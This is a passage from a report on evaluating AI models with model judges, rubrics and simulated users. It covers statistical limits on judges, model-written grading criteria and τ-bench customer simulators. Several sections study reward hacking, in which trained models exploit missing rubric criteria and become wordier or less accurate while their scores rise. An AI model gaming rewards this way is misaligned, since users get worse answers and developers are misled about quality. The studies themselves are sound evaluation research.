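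A poorly informed judge can also make a model's work worse. In one test, a model revised its text in response to a judge's complaints. When the judge couldn't see the task, the share of the user's constraints that the text met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback instead raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, which is a more realistic case because many judges never see the hidden instructions that the model was following.

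The study deserves some caution. The researchers wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Results went in the predicted direction for 50, and only 32 met the threshold the researchers had set. The study's measurements are therefore more useful than the theory behind its predictions, which treats a judge as a kind of thermostat.

Grading criteria also give a judge information that it would otherwise lack. On the long spreadsheet and modelling tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a model judge a rubric raised the correlation between its scores and expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627. Its earlier instructions came from someone without financial expertise, so better instructions might have closed part of that gap without a rubric. Human graders using the rubric agreed much more closely with the lead expert, with a correlation of 0.965. Whether models can write such criteria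 themselves is a separate question.

The most favourable recent result for model judges of professional work comes from *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from finance. Its automated evaluator scores each answer against a rubric and audits its claims. Two senior experts compared pairs of answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The evaluator matched the final verdict on 73.3% of random pairs, while the two experts agreed with each other on 71%.

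These two figures measure different things, though, because a final verdict is less noisy than one expert's opinion and therefore easier to match. If the third expert always sided with one of the other two, an individual expert matched the final verdict on about 85% of pairs, although the expert's own opinion helped decide that verdict. The evaluator's ability probably falls between what the two comparisons suggest, close to an expert's but not clearly equal to it.

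### How many expert labels can a judge save?

A developer who wants to know how often a new model's answers are acceptable may be able to afford expert verdicts on only a few of them. The obvious compromise is to have a model judge score many answers and use the experts' verdicts to correct its scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much this can save.

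For each answer, let s be the expert's verdict, 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The expert's verdict counts as the truth. Three numbers describe the situation:

- b is the share of answers that are acceptable, or the model's true score.
- p is the chance that the judge accepts an acceptable answer.
- q is the chance that the judge rejects an unacceptable one.

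From these follow the judge's agreement with the experts and its bias, which is how far its average score is from the true one:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Take a strong model with b = 0.9 and a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4. Out of 1,000 answers, the typical result is:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 810 | 90 | 900 |
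| Unacceptable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 850 answers, or 85%, the same as GPT-4's well-known rate on MT-Bench. It gives the model a score of 87% instead of the experts' 90%, so its bias is −0.03. However, a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the experts more often, on 90% of answers.

High agreement also puts only a loose limit on bias. If agreement is 85%, the judge's score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Leading models often differ by two or three points, but the judge might overrate one and underrate another, so without further information only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee that it had ranked them correctly.

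Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, removes the bias. The judge scores N answers that no expert has seen. It also scores a smaller set of n answers that experts have marked, and the difference between the two sets of verdicts serves as the correction:

estimate = (average of s̃ over N answers) + (average of s − s̃ over n answers)

In the example, the first average is about 0.87 and the second about 0.03, which gives the true score of 0.90. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. But the correction is estimated from only n answers, and here it is more uncertain than the average of the experts' verdicts alone. The variance of s is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the variance of s − s̃ is 0.149, because the judge and the experts disagree on 15% of answers. Even with unlimited judge labels, 1,000 expert labels used this way would give an estimate only as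 precise as about 600 expert labels used alone.

The solution is to give the judge less weight. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the estimate becomes

estimate = λ × (average of s̃ over N answers) + (average of s − λs̃ over n answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula again. If N is very large, the first average is almost exact and only the second contributes to the variance of the estimate:

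[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, s̃) + λ² Var(s̃)] / n

This variance is lowest when λ = Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃), where it equals Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Experts alone would give Var(s)/n, so n expert labels combined with unlimited judge labels give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same two kinds of labels, unless it has extra information about how the judge behaves on different questions.

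In the example, the covariance is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.027, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.1131. Therefore

ρ² = 0.027² / (0.09 × 0.1131) ≈ 0.07

and 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 1.077. A developer with 1,000 expert labels who adds a million verdicts from this judge gets the precision of about 1,077 expert labels.

### Why the saving stops at a factor of two

This judge was poor at spotting bad answers, so a better one would save more. But if a judge's agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the model's own score, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels.

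Suppose a judge catches every bad answer from the same model and has an agreement of 90%. It is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 answers, all of them good answers that it rejects. It also correctly rejects 100 bad ones, so a rejection is equally likely to be the model's mistake or the judge's, and only an expert can tell which. For this judge ρ² is 0.44, which makes 1,000 expert labels worth 1,800.

The general proof starts by replacing each verdict with c, the true share of acceptable answers among those that received it. In the original example, c is 810/870, or 93%, for the answers that the judge accepted, and 90/130, or 69%, for those it rejected. Relabelling two verdicts in this way leaves the strength of the correlation unchanged, and the correlation can now be written as

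ρ² = 1 − (average of c(1 − c)) / (b(1 − b))

The average of c(1 − c) measures how much doubt remains after the judge gives its verdict. Dorner and colleagues show that if agreement lies between 50% and b, this average is at least (1 − b)/2. Substituting gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), so the value of the expert labels rises by a factor of at most 2b. Since b is at most 1, the factor is at most 2.

The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. It is a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes, and a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. The theorem is therefore discouraging only when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. This is likely for new models, because they are often better than the models available to judge them.

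In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues had leading models of 2024 judge one another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The factor stayed below two except when strong judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. When judges gave a degree of confidence instead of a plain verdict, the factor rose but stayed below two for models at or near the judge's level.

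### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem concerns tasks where judging and doing are about equally hard. Multiple-choice exams are the clearest case, because a judge without an answer key has to answer the question itself. When judging is much easier, such as when the judge can run a program to see whether it works, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model, and experts can have far fewer answers to check. Giving the judge a good reference answer or the right source document can have the same effect. The theorem also assumes that the developer picks answers for the experts at random, and more careful sampling can do somewhat better.

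Knowing the judge's error rates from another source would also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates at which a judge accepts good and bad answers into the estimate. In the simplest version, a developer who knows p and q needs no new expert labels. The judge accepts a share of answers equal to bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), and solving for b in the example gives (0.87 − 0.6)/0.3 = 0.9, the true score.

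Those rates come from older tasks and may not hold for the new model. Suppose the new model writes in an unfamiliar way, so that the judge accepts only 85% of its good answers instead of 90%. The judge's overall acceptance rate falls to 82.5%, and the formula estimates the model's true score at 75%. The five-point error in the judge's assumed acceptance rate for good answers causes a 15-point error in the model's estimated score, and the developer would need experts to discover it.

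More importantly, the theorem is about measuring a model, and a judge that is almost useless for measurement may still give useful feedback for training. Suppose the judge from the example compares one good and one bad answer and prefers whichever it accepts. If its two verdicts are independent, it accepts the good answer and rejects the bad one 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time, and does the reverse 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the time. Otherwise it gives both answers the same verdict and has no preference. When it has a preference, it is right in 36 cases out of 42, or 86%. Training could make good use of that signal, even though the judge adds only 77 labels' worth of precision to a measurement.

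The judge's signal is safe to train on only if the bad answers it accepts are a random mixture. If they share some feature, such as a confident tone, training teaches the model to produce that feature, and the reward rises while quality falls. Detecting this requires measuring the trained model again, and the limit on what a judge can save then applies in full.

The same theorem applies to human judges. If crowdworkers are no more accurate than the model they assess, their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels, no matter how many are collected.

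### Judges that go out of date

A developer who has collected expert labels may want to train a judge on them and keep using it as new models arrive. Singh, Xu and colleagues studied how well such judges last in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They trained three open models to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt. They then tested the judges on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

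Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. It had to choose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The researchers trained three judge models in three ways each, and all nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training new judges on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

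Outdated training doesn't explain the whole loss, because the same three models did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers even before any training as judges. Part of the loss probably arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining still made up for most of the loss. In six of the nine cases, the new judge was at least as accurate on the strong answers as the old judge had been on the weak ones. The losses also depend on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam, Singh and colleagues' full results show losses of only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

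New questions could be harder for a model to judge than new answers to familiar questions. When the researchers tested judges on fresh answers to problems from the training set, some scored up to 10 points higher than on problems they had never seen, possibly because they had learned the solutions to the training problems. A new capability usually brings both unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers, so a test that changes only one will make a judge look more reliable than it is.

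The labels in this experiment came from a program that compared each solution with the known result, not from preferences, so the researchers could label tens of thousands of new answers at almost no cost. The experiment can't show whether a judge of bedside manner or legal drafting would become outdated faster or more slowly, but it does show that such a judge would need fresh, correct labels for each new generation of models. Where only experts can supply those labels, developers would have to hire them again to retrain the judge.

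The researchers also took judges trained on the weaker models' answers and gave them a shorter round of training on the stronger models' answers. This closed about half of the gap to a fully retrained judge for one of the three models and little or none of it for the other two.

### Shared mistakes and self-preference

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers 85 correctly and model B answers 95, and both are right on every question that the judge gets right. Of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, A answers five correctly, and the judge marks those answers wrong. On the other 15, A makes the same mistake as the judge and gets credit for it, so A scores 95. Model B answers 15 of the 20 correctly, so it scores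 only 85.

The judge has put the two models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always happens when the questions have two possible answers and the better models correctly answer every question that the judge does. In that situation, the judge can increase the value of expert labels by at most 12.5%. The example is extreme, but earlier research on image classifiers and similar systems found that the better of two systems is usually right on most of the items the weaker one gets right. Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, also ranked ten leading models badly when it marked them against its own answers, though it did not completely reverse their order.

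Random mistakes do much less harm. In a simulation by the same researchers, a judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random still ranked the models almost perfectly. So a developer choosing a judge should consider which mistakes it makes as well as how many. This also matters when a panel of judges votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge and their agreement is misleading.

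A judge is most likely to share the mistakes in an answer when it wrote the answer itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, approved their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or had written the reference itself, and smaller when it had a human reference. The gap can't be a fair response to better work, because the analysts had marked all of these answers wrong.

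This could happen for two reasons. A model may favour text that resembles its own. Singh and colleagues did not let models judge their own answers, partly because earlier work had found that models can recognise them. Alternatively, the model may make the same mistake when judging as it made when answering. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style might fix the first problem but would not fix the second. The effect of references fits the second explanation well, since a human reference corrects the mistake without hiding which model wrote the answer.

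## Can models write the grading criteria themselves?

A good rubric can make a mediocre model a much more accurate judge, but experts take a long time to write one. HealthBench needed 262 physicians. Developers therefore often ask a language model to write the criteria as well as apply them. On familiar questions, this works well enough to improve a model, especially if the model writing the criteria has a good answer to work from. However, model-written rubrics often leave out half or more of what experts would list, and a model in training can learn to exploit the omissions.

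### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the procedure that most later work follows:

1. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for one particular question and gives each a weight.
2. The model being trained writes several answers to the question (16 in their experiments).
3. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, for every answer.
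4. The training program computes the reward, which is the weighted share of criteria met.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

With positive weights, the reward lies between 0 and 1:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit, a measure of the acidity, by the patient's weight and by 0.3. This gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. Here are four of the criteria, applied to two invented answers:

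| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: give 780 mEq | Answer B: give 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | Met | Met |
| Takes account of the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Met |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 11/16 = 0.69 | 13/16 = 0.81 |

Someone who knew the formula but had never treated such a patient would probably leave out the last criterion. Answer A, which recommends more than five times the right dose, would then score 11/11 (1.00) and answer B 8/11 (0.73), so training would favour answer A.

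The judge's marks are also less mechanical than the formula suggests. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had two models mark AI-written research reports against criteria from experienced AI researchers. The models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing the right items. The criteria that take the most expertise to write may also be the hardest to apply.

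### What a reference answer adds

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They then tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
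| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on rubrics written by a model that could see a reference answer worked about as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics. This is impressive because the test criteria came from the same project as the physicians' rubrics, which gave those rubrics an advantage. But the model had help from the reference answer. In the bicarbonate example, the reference answer already included the dose of 150 mEq, and the model only had to turn it into a criterion.

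Without reference answers, model-written rubrics fell short, by an amount that depended on which model wrote them. In a further comparison without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, close to the physicians' result, while those by five other models led to between 31.1% and 32.7%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that purely synthetic rubrics still miss subtle requirements in high-stakes fields.

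The researchers also tried removing all the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because writing a good one requires anticipating how a model is likely to go wrong.

### What models leave out

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much the source of the criteria matters to a judge. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, including HelpSteer3. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Model judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one:

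| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Each judge saw the same answers with both sets of criteria, and human criteria made it 22 to 28 points more accurate than its own did. The researchers chose pairs of answers that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per request, picked at random.

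The criteria that models leave out often concern whether a question can be answered. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required requesting the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared generated criteria with physicians' criteria. Qwen3-14B, an open model, wrote rubrics for HealthBench conversations. By an automatic measure of similarity, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no match among the model's, and 56% of the model's had none among the physicians'. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the model's criteria had no match.

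In one of the conversations, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wanted the answer to tell her to work with the staff, who could stabilise her while she waited for transport, and to raise her hips if the umbilical cord came out before the baby. They deducted points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's criteria were sensible but general, such as recommending a transfer and listing warning signs.

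The model also got the points wrong. Five of its ten criteria describe good conduct but carry negative points, such as −4 for not downplaying the urgency. An answer that met all ten would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero. A stronger model might avoid this mistake, but someone would have to read the rubric to find it.

The physicians' list has flaws too. One criterion rewards advising light pressure during a long labour, and another deducts points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. How closely a model's rubric matches an expert's is therefore an imperfect measure of its quality.

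As a remedy, Dhole and Agichtein proposed showing the model the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar conversations. This cut the share of missing criteria from 56% to 41%. It also raised the rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55, but the model repeated itself more.

### Better automatic methods

Another approach is to derive the criteria from preferences. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model a preferred and a rejected answer and ask it for criteria that explain the choice. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it prefers the same answer. If experts made the original choices, this could put some of their tacit knowledge into words. For the medical questions in this dataset, however, reward models chose the preferred answers.

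Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 70.1% on a set of standard tests, compared with 61.7% for the best existing model of similar size. The benefit for medical training was small. Training with the new reward model raised one model's HealthBench score from 21.6% to 23.8%, compared with 22.7% with the best alternative.

Researchers can also use expert examples to correct a bad rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on research writing, a model's first rubrics gave model-written text higher scores than expert writing. They penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose and rewarded polish as if it were skill. The researchers repeatedly showed a second model where the rubrics had gone wrong and asked it to revise the instructions for writing them. With the fourth revision, the expert writing scored higher.

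The strongest evidence in favour of automatic rubrics comes from Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*. They work at Handshake AI, one of the companies that supply expert annotators. Their method collects answers from a strong model and a weak one, then builds a rubric in three stages:

- **Select.** A model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from the weak model's.
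- **Add.** The model looks for gaps. For example, it writes a deliberately bad answer, a reviewer lists the faults, and any fault that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion.
- **Prune.** The program removes criteria that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's, along with criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

To test the generated rubrics, the researchers ranked answers from eight models, once with a generated rubric and once with an expert's. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 over four benchmarks, 9% higher than the 0.393 of the best earlier automatic method. Some of the eight models were newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, so the rubrics had to work on better answers than that model could produce.

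The improvement closes only about 6% of the gap between 0.393 and a perfect 1. A score of 1 isn't quite a fair target, since two experts writing rubrics separately would also rank answers somewhat differently, and Tkachenko and colleagues don't report by how much. But their result on RubricBench also suggests that most of the gap remains. Rubricon's rubrics picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, even with similarly scored pairs left out. With human rubrics, the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested typically scored above 80%.

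Training results are more encouraging. A 9-billion-parameter model scored about 0.61 on unseen HealthBench questions before training, 0.708 after training with the best earlier method's rubrics, and 0.739 after training with Rubricon's, all marked against physicians' criteria. The researchers used physicians' rubrics to choose their training settings but don't report how well a model trained on those rubrics did, so the gap between training on Rubricon's rubrics and training on physicians' rubrics is unknown. Gunjal and colleagues' older results suggest it could be small on this benchmark.

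Generated rubrics can train a model nearly as well as experts' rubrics, even though the two rank answers very differently. A likely explanation is that many of the generated rubrics' errors are specific to one question and average out over thousands of questions, as noise in preference labels does, though an omission that recurs in every rubric does not. The researchers still recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which they say takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

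### Why an omission does more harm in training

In the bicarbonate example, suppose that one in ten of a model's answers recommends the full 780 mEq, like answer A, and the rest resemble answer B. The model's average score is 0.80 under the complete rubric and 0.75 under the rubric without the specialist's criterion. When used as a test, the incomplete rubric is therefore off by only about 0.05.

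Training with the incomplete rubric gives answers like A the higher reward, so they become more common. If training continues until every answer is like A, the model scores a perfect 1.00 on the incomplete rubric, while its score on the complete rubric has fallen to 0.69. This is reward over-optimisation again, but a more accurate judge can't prevent it, because the judge marked every listed criterion correctly.

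Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in practice. They trained a model on automatically generated medical rubrics, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

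About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking whether its claims were true or whether it avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Physicians have the same difficulty, as in HealthBench, where 76% of the weight rewards inclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. They also ran each experiment once, and the panel consisted of models, which may make the same mistakes.

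*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar collapse but attributes it to the scoring arithmetic. Training on medical rubrics raised a model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

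The paper's explanation is that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria. In the bicarbonate example, even with the specialist's criterion on the list, a one-line answer giving only the right dose would score 5/16 (0.31), less than half of answer A's score. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

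That is good evidence that how the criteria are added up matters, but most of the loss remained. The researchers' full method, which also adds a description of what would make each group fail, still reached only 36.8. They also found missing criteria in their tests. When they added an unnecessary, high-risk medical test to answers, the reward hardly changed, because no criterion forbade it. Both explanations can be true, and a developer would need to write the important criterion and also stop trivial ones from outweighing it.

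Some newer methods repair rubrics automatically. *RubricArmor* (2026) does so before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. They can fix a fault only if something in the process identifies it as a fault.

### Criteria for something new

None of these studies tests rubrics for a behaviour that nobody had seen before. Important criteria are probably most likely to be missing from such rubrics. This inference is fairly strong because the methods that improve model-written rubrics mostly draw on earlier expert work: reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*, physicians' rubrics for similar questions in *RubricRAG*, recorded preferences in *OpenRubrics* and examples of expert writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*. A capability without precedent has few or none of these.

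Rubricon can work without them, but its pruning rule carries a different risk. The rule is based on the assumption that a criterion is probably bad if a weaker model meets it more often than a stronger one. That is usually reasonable, but it fails when the stronger model has developed a new fault. If a new model flatters its users more than an older one, the older model will meet a criterion against flattery more often, and the rule may delete the criterion that would have caught the problem.

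Writing deliberately bad answers and turning their faults into criteria produced the largest single gain in Rubricon's first round, raising the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. The same technique might expose faults that have not been seen before, if the reviewing model can recognise them.

Experts can miss new faults too, especially if they write their criteria before seeing any outputs. RubricBench's annotators wrote theirs this way and still anticipated far more faults than the models did, but the requests were familiar kinds. No one has tested whether experts would still anticipate more faults than models on an unfamiliar capability.

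## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Developers can use rubrics and model judges to assess finished work, but many agents have to interact with a person while they work. A customer-service agent has to ask for an order number, explain what the shop's rules allow and get permission before it changes anything. The customer's replies depend on what the agent says, so a developer can't test a new agent by replaying an old conversation. The new agent may ask a different question, and then the recorded reply won't make sense.

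The agent therefore needs a user who can respond to whatever it does. Reinforcement learning may take thousands of conversations, many of them with an agent that isn't yet good enough to use with customers. Developers usually use a user simulator, a model that plays the user. In 2026, researchers replaced the simulator with people and found them harder to deal with and harder to please than the simulator.

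### How developers make a simulator

Developers usually simulate a user by giving an ordinary chat model a goal and some facts about a person, and telling it to reply as that person would. This requires no human data. However, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) points out that chat models, which are trained to be good assistants, write more cooperative and better-organised messages than real users do. The paper instead proposes fine-tuning a model on logs of real conversations to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's. Its example, UserLM-8B, has 8 billion parameters.

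A simulated user can follow its instructions without behaving like a real person. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests 20 assistants on simulated users, the simulators passed an audit 95.7% of the time on average. The audit checked whether they kept to their assigned personality and facts, not whether a real person of that kind would have said the same things. Experts can also approve of simulated users who differ from real people. Physicians rated the virtual patients in *DischargeBench* (2026) well at least 91% of the time on every criterion, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that real people's messages about health seemed richer and more specific than simulated ones.

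### A customer-service task from τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) at the company Sierra built *τ-bench*, the best-known test of agents with simulated users. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In the original version, GPT-4 played every customer, which cost about $0.23 per shop task.

In one task, the simulator's instructions say that it is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If she can only do one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The task should then go like this:

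1. The simulator opens the conversation. The agent can't see the simulator's instructions, only the shop's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders.
2. The agent finds the order. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both.
3. The agent works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64, and tells her both figures.
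4. She chooses the return, and the agent records it and refunds her credit card.
5. The simulator ends the conversation with a stop marker.

A program then gives a reward of 1 if the shop's database is in exactly the expected state and the agent's messages contain both figures, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues refined each instruction until they believed it allowed only one correct outcome, so that nobody would have to judge the conversation. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. An agent could break the rules by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm and still get a reward of 1.

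The researchers also checked the simulator by reading failed airline conversations, and attributed no more than 4% of the failures to it. This check could catch cases where the simulator made the agent fail unfairly, but not cases where it made the job too easy, because they did not examine the successful conversations.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for that opposite error. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks and then fill in a survey about the agent. The participants were split into three separate groups, and each group covered every task. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both the people and the models.

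To compare simulators with people, they built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six parts. Four concern behaviour, and each compares how often simulators and people do certain things. If the simulator's figure is M and the human figure is H, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated customers and with real ones on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the two groups' survey answers.

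DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators:

| Part of the index | One group of people against another | DeepSeek-V3.1 against people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information users give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Uncertainty and clarifying questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
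| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index (average) | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The simulators were too cooperative. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, hit an error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, added that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulators also gave more details at once than people did and were less likely to accuse the agent.

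This made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. UserLM-8B and three other models fine-tuned to behave like people produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

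Simulated ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed. A uniform overestimate would do little harm in training, because reward models learn from the gap between two scores. Training suffers when a simulator gives high ratings to conversations that annoy people, and an average error doesn't show how often that happens.

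More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku slightly beat Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models were an exception, improving from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. A model can also do well on one part of the index and poorly overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's success rate as well as a second group of people did, but its overall score of 60.3 was one of the lowest. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might still reasonably choose it.

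The researchers tried to fix this on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after mistakes. It became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and didn't become more emotional. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

τ-bench's automatic reward didn't match people's opinions either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for both rewards. So the reward missed much of what users valued, though the participants could also have misjudged whether a task had succeeded.

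The researchers used a model on the human data too, keeping only the conversations and surveys that GPT-5 passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who behaved oddly, the remaining participants would look more alike than customers really are.

### When simulation makes an agent look worse

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the simulator, and the agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could easily mistake the roughly nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

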